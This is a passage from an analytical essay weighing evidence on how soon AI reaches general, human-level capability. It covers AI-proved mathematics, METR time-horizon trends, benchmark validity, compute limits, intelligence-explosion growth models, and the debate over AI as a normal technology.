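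djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

These proofs refute the simplest version of the Deutschian objection, since nobody had written them down for a model to recombine. A subtler version is that proving a statement someone else has posed is not the same as explaining anything. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results. Aaronson says mathematicians will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an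 empty triumph*, arguing that a real proof must give people understanding, so this one doesn't qualify.

A system that settles hard questions without helping people understand the answers is still very capable, whatever we call it, and may be more worrying. The complaint that AI's answers don't help people understand also doesn't fit every case, since people can read a five-page paper in an afternoon.

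Deutsch's followers have difficulty saying what would count as a new explanation. If creativity is all or nothing, no partial success counts as evidence of it, and they can dismiss each new result after the fact as a recombination. A fairer test would be to train a model only on texts from before some great discovery and see whether it comes up with the idea. They also often cite the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean making it. If that rules out confident forecasts that AGI will come soon, it also rules out confident forecasts that the necessary breakthrough is far away.

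### Does success in mathematics transfer?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons why it may not mean much outside mathematics. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that volunteers and researchers built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like Lean or mathlib. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which many people expected to change the world but which led to very little.

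The point about human guidance is sound for the Riemann hypothesis but much weaker for the October results. A company can't give months of expert attention to each of 4,000 problems, and three hours of computing leaves little time for it. Outsiders can't rule out some human help, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), with good reason, that the company had said almost nothing about its method, and concluded that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality.

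Deep Blue is a poor comparison in one respect, because it could only play chess, while many of the models that prove theorems also write software and play games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team thinks the Riemann proof and success on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the same abilities, namely working out goals, planning, memory and exploration.

A case from July shows how uneven the transfer can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, yet it scored very badly on ARC-AGI-3. In one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's overall score tripled and that it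 completed all six levels of that game. This suggests the model could reason well enough to play but kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but Astra's results about five weeks later support it.

That is a small example of a much larger limit. Someone who starts a new job gets better at it for years, while a model with fixed weights can improve only by keeping notes. Notes can be surprisingly effective. Frieder's agents, for example, learn each game by recording confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, without any change to their weights. But a game takes hours, so success at it is weak evidence that notes could replace years of experience in a hospital or a law firm.

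Transfer probably depends most on having an easy and trustworthy way to check results. Reinforcement learning requires one to reward good attempts, and a model requires one to catch its mistakes as it works. Such checks make a difference even within mathematics. Aaronson writes that by late November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Of the 372 October results, 42% had a complete certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired another 14. Three out of roughly 216 uncertified results is a low failure rate by human standards, but few people can have read the proofs closely by then.

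Outside mathematics, answers gradually become harder to check. A program can pass its tests and still not do what it was meant to do. A drug trial gives a reliable answer, but it takes several years and is very expensive. There is no universally accepted way to grade a business strategy or a peace proposal. We should therefore expect progress to remain fastest where computers can check the work, and to be slower and less reliable elsewhere. Marcus says he predicted this pattern in 2024, and the evidence supports him on this point.

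Some dangerous work is easy to check, so AI could be dangerous even if it remained poor at tasks that are hard to check. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has succeeded, and an AI researcher can often measure within days whether a change to the training method has produced a better model. An AI could be very good at both hacking and AI research even if it were hopeless at running a hospital.

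## Do measured trends show that general intelligence is near?

Many people who expect AGI soon measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate, rather than argue about what intelligence requires. They most often use a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart endlessly, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

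### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can mark. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

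*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only with the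 last group.

In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth was slower in earlier years. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

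### Extending the line

A person works roughly 2,000 hours in a year, which is 74 times the current horizon of 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a horizon of one work-year in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about 43 months, until mid-2030. If the doubling time is calculated from only the two endpoints, one hour and 27 hours about 20 months apart, it is 4.2 months, and AI would reach one work-year in 26 months.

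Errors in the current time horizon affect forecasts much less than errors in its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It remains untested whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower than it was.

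The measurement is least reliable for long tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimated times for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the results, since the January revision cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

The same proportional increase in task length may also not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, look less impressive. This effect can't explain the progress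 since March 2025, because the horizon was already past that easier range by then.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a temperature scale does, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. That seems right, but task length is still worth tracking because it has a practical meaning that an abstract score lacks. The bigger problem is that people infer too much from a long horizon. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would complete half of all year-long software projects of a certain kind, but it could still fall well short of AGI if it were poor at other work.

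### Reliability, judgement and other fields

Most jobs require a success rate above 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and *b* is 1. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of 16 minutes. METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons, because doing so would require many very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. If that is right, the model's 99% horizon on this curve would reach 27 hours after 6.6 more doublings, or about two years at the current pace.

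Progress is harder to measure on work without a checkable answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Presumably a design could clear the bar without being good enough to use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models' judgement is improving, but nobody can convert grades like these into a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

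METR has found exponential growth in other fields similar to software's, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's is ten doublings behind, which is three years at the current pace and nearly six at the older one. This assumes that every field improves equally fast, but progress is probably slower where computers can't check the work.

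### Do benchmark scores measure usefulness?

Sceptics argue that a model can get much better at tests without getting much better at jobs. The history of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asked models to fix real problems in open-source software, gives them some support. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that in February OpenAI declared the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw inflates scores and the second lowers them, so a score near the top had become almost impossible to interpret.

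AI-written code that passes a benchmark's tests may still not be good enough to use. Human maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected to the quality of the code and to its disregard for the project's conventions. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. Anthropic's leading public model thus still fails about half the time by this more realistic standard, though on tasks that no 2024 model could have been expected to do well.

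Tests of AI research have a similar weakness. METR (2026) noted in July that most lack a good human comparison. An agent might also solve textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

In early 2025 METR also tested usefulness directly, in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The leading models at the time had horizons of about an hour, so they could do many of METR's test tasks, but they still slowed down experienced developers doing similar work.

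The two findings are compatible. METR times people who are new to a project. A developer who has worked on it for years may need far less time for the same job and know a lot that the AI doesn't. A 27-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new freelancer does in 27 hours than to what an experienced employee does in that time.

The follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, produced more favourable but much less reliable results. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and another 47 developers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures very weak evidence of how large the benefit was, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided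 tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who would have to work without AI.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore a good reason to distrust benchmarks as a measure of usefulness. But the models and the way developers use them have changed too much since then for it to be a good guide to the AI of late 2026.

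### The gap inside the AI companies

Better evidence now comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledged in November that the company's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, in the six months before an earlier OpenAI report, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

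*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such data to argue against extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam estimates METR-style horizons for the companies' models from their scores on a broad index of benchmarks. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes, by Naam's figures) and 41 times as long as the one at Google (about nine minutes). The gap also widened between June and October, because performance on OpenAI's real tasks improved much more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

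The choice of 80% makes the gap look especially large. At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon is roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27, though the models in the two measurements differ. One objection that Naam takes up is that some real tasks are impossible. If one in ten can't be done by anyone, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a ninefold gap is large, and it pushes back the date of a one-year horizon:

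| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 3 hours (OpenAI's real tasks, about 50%) | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's real tasks, 80%) | 13.3 | 48 months | 93 months |

Even the longest of these delays ends in 2034, so someone who accepts Naam's low starting point but keeps either growth rate should still expect AI that can do year-long software projects well within "decades". The slower growth that Naam describes would matter far more. If the 12-minute horizon doubled only every two years, it would take almost 27 years to reach 2,000 hours. But four months of data from one company can't establish a rate like that, especially since employees may give a better model harder tasks.

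### Can the inputs keep growing?

Growth in computing power has sustained much of this exponential trend. The computing power of the chips that companies buy each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The capacity to run agents grew an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than computing power, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

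Growth of 2.5 times a year is nearly a hundredfold in five years, and several of the inputs it requires can't grow nearly that fast. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory and chip packaging hinder faster growth. A hundredfold increase in computing would fit within that electricity supply only if chips became far more efficient.

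Money is another limit. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Companies can keep borrowing at that rate only while lenders believe AI will earn enough to repay them. The supply of good human-written text is also finite. Reinforcement learning eases that shortage, but mostly for work a computer can check.

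At present the time horizon doubles 2.5 times for each doubling in chip sales. If that ratio held and chip sales took 18 months to double instead of nine, the horizon would double every 7.2 months. That is roughly the older trend, and it would lead to a one-year horizon in 2030. The trend would stall completely only if computing power stopped growing and nothing replaced that growth.

But the ratio probably won't hold. Growth in chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, while time horizons began to grow faster. This suggests that better methods matter a lot, but some of the acceleration may not be repeatable. Developers used to spend very little of their computing power on reinforcement learning, so they could expand that spending much faster than their total supply. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can't keep outgrowing the total. On its page about time horizons, METR reports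 no evidence that the exponential growth is slowing. It also points out that a curve that will eventually flatten looks exponential at first, and that small differences in the early data lead to very different predictions of where it will level off.

Those who expect the trend to continue reply that efficiency gains and AI labour can make up for scarcer chips. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment had no group without AI, and running time is unusually easy to measure, but the result shows how AI labour might help produce efficiency gains that have the same effect as extra chips.

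METR also estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic as a whole was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

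More AI labour doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. But tasks that are hard to automate may take up a growing share of researchers' time. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek points out that the supply of computing power had also grown substantially, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agents. If new ideas need large experiments to test them, adding AI labour is a poor substitute for adding chips.

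### What the next two years could reveal

By late 2028, METR's time horizon would be about 2,700 hours if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and about 290 hours if the doubling time lengthened to seven months. This difference will be hard to measure, because to time someone on a 2,000-hour task, METR would have to pay that person for a year. It will increasingly have to rely on estimates, so its chart will become less useful as the two predictions diverge.

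Real work would be a better test. Agents at OpenAI now complete about half of three-hour research tasks without help. By late 2028, they would complete half of 300-hour projects (nearly two months of full-time work) at the fast pace, or half of roughly 32-hour projects at the slower pace. If Naam is right that performance on real work improves much more slowly than benchmark scores, the projects they can complete half the time might still be shorter than a working day. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to keep the mix of tasks constant, publish the failures, and let the people who need the results decide what counts as success.

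To settle the dispute about inputs, we would need to observe a year in which growth in computing power clearly slows. If agents' horizons on real work kept doubling every few months through that year, efficiency and AI labour would be making up the difference. If the doubling slowed too, the sceptics would have the better explanation of the trend so far. If the supply of chips keeps growing as fast as it does now, we won't learn which side is right about inputs, even from two more years of rapid progress.

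## Would human-level AI quickly become far more capable and change the world?

The time-horizon trends come from years when people still did most AI research. If AI systems took over that research, progress could be much faster than those trends suggest. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in the mid-1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

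"Unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine can be better than the last while the improvements shrink. If the first redesign made a machine 50% better, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never reach two and a half times the starting level. Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, compared with how much each one helps to find the next.

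### A simple growth model

Suppose that AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Let *S* be the quality of the software, measured so that doubling *S* lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Each doubling of *S* then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, each doubling needs twice as much effort as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the time stays the same. If *r* is ½, each doubling needs four times the effort, and a doubled workforce takes twice as long over it. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

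| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.5 years | 53 years |

When *r* is above 1, *S* doubles so fast that it becomes infinite in a finite time, about 41 months if *r* is 2. *S* can't become infinite in reality, so *r* must eventually fall, but we can't use the model to work out how far *S* would get first.

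An *r* below 1 rules out an explosion, but software could still make a large and sudden jump if it started improving fast enough. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, every time in the table would be twelve times shorter, and even with *r* at 0.7, software would improve 32-fold in ten months before progress became slow.

Estimates of *r* are rough because research effort and software quality are hard to measure. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The critical value of 1 is within that range and close to the central value, so these estimates don't settle whether *r* is above 1.

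### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth isn't enough. In 1960, when world population growth was accelerating, one model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

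This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts a thousandfold explosion. It has less force against the claim that AI will make research five or ten times faster for a few years, because that claim doesn't require growth to continue through many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad next objects that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held only because companies spent vastly more on research. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research.

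The growth model already includes this effect, since each doubling of *S* takes more effort than the last at any value of *r*. Thorstad's chip example implies a high *r* of about 5. Over those 43 years, effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while capacity doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times. Chip progress didn't explode, because doubling a chip's capacity doesn't let it do the work of twice as many chip researchers, as doubling the capability of AI software might for AI research. Drug research is a much less encouraging precedent for rapid growth, and nobody knows which of the two AI research will resemble.

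Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad adds that new hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, and the part that can't be sped up may shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

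He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if they draw too much power. These limits constrain hardware much more than software. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. In chess, each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise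 in rating means an exponential rise in odds.

Thorstad asked his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. A year later, METR published one, the time horizon. It is an imperfect measure of intelligence, but a better answer than any Thorstad had seen when he wrote.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes earlier arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that greater intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that the mathematician Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy ideas were plentiful, can't show that the pattern would last. He also thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent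 than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom, whose argument is more detailed, expects an explosion if a lot of design effort goes into AI while improvements remain easy. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's examples of quick improvement, such as training an AI on a larger library, but sees no reason to think such gains would continue for long.

### Would AI researchers run out of chips?

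However many AI researchers there were, they would still have to test their ideas, and experiments need computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses a standard formula from economics to describe this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It can be written as

research speed = labour^*a* × computing^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the importance of labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computing matter about equally, so *a* is ½. Ten times as much labour on the same chips then makes research only √10, or about 3.2, times as fast.

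This makes an explosion harder. If better software adds labour but no computing power for experiments, progress accelerates only when *a* × *r* is above 1. With *a* at ½, *r* would have to be above 2, so an *r* of 1.5 would produce an explosion in the simpler model but a slowdown in this one.

Those who expect an explosion can reply that AI researchers would choose better experiments, catch mistakes before running an experiment and learn more from small tests. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If that amount halved whenever *S* doubled, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and the condition for an explosion would again be that *r* is above 1. Sceptics can answer that some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at full size. If the most advanced models keep growing, those tests may never need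 less computing.

### What the AI companies' own figures show

Some evidence now comes from companies whose AI already does part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

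Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models judged how far AI had automated them. An AI isn't an ideal judge of its own contribution, but the rise is too large to dismiss for that reason. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. The last tasks could take much longer if they are the hardest.

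The public version of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed relies on an index of benchmark scores. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The public data alone are therefore consistent with a modest speed-up, and the case for a doubling depends partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

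Cotra argues that AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Training compute also contributes to progress, so to double the overall pace, research methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. With *a* at ½, the labour needed rises with the square of that speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to *a*. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the labour speed-up before Cotra's last adjustment is about 6 with *a* at ½, but 3.4 with *a* at ¾ and 39 with *a* at ¼.

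A doubled pace also doesn't show that *r* is high enough for an explosion. If AI gave researchers a single large boost and then stopped getting better at research, progress would jump and then gradually slow. Cotra notes that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old speed. To tell whether *r* is high enough, researchers would have to see whether the pace keeps rising. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

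Anthropic's safety rules include an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's doubts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models' poor ability to learn limits how useful they are. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

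The main reason was mathematics, where AI had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value a proof partly because it can lead to new theory. AI companies mostly want a method that works, so a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas would be worth more to them than to mathematicians. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which a researcher friend of his thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

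This is a good argument that AI research doesn't need a genius. But a computer can check a proof conclusively with little computing power, while the only sure way to find out whether a training method works in a very large model is to train one. Patel's comparison with mathematics is therefore weakest for the experiments that need the most chips.

Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They discussed the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed supply of chips until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance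 of a software-only singularity by 2029 at over 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

According to Patel, both men consider their disagreement fairly small. Even the sceptic in this debate gives about a one-in-six chance to an event that Thorstad thinks deserves very little credence. Erdil's median of 2040 also means he expects full automation well within "decades", with or without an explosion.

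### AI as a normal technology

A jump in capability inside a company wouldn't automatically change the world outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects arrive gradually and that people can keep under control. A normal technology in this sense can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did.

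*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into stages. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion is the spread of those products as people adopt them and adapt their work and habits to them. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage, and each stage has its own speed limits.

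Researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, which slows invention. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but the field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually. They say their main argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most benefits and risks arise when people use AI.

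Innovation is slow wherever mistakes can do serious damage and developers can't simulate the task well. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to make each version safe enough to collect the data for the next. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale those up quickly.

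Diffusion can take even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A very capable AI may have little power if people restrict its access and monitor what it does, and technology can make the people who use it more powerful. In some fields, more intelligence may not help much. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because much of the remaining error is due to chance.

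### The AI Futures Project's reply

Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures, answered with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six claims. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy AI systems, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own models immediately, so an intelligence explosion wouldn't depend on anyone else adopting AI.

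The point about AI companies is sound, and hospitals' slow adoption of AI is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. But the point doesn't show that the rest of the economy would change quickly. For example, a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan is still far from letting it treat the patient.

AI Futures sees the speed of innovation as limited mostly by how much data an AI needs to learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the task doesn't inherently require two decades. A reader replied that evolution may have already given people much of the necessary circuitry, which an AI would have to learn from scratch. Efficient learning also can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. The group agrees that self-improvement would be gradual, but points out that continuous progress can still be extremely fast.

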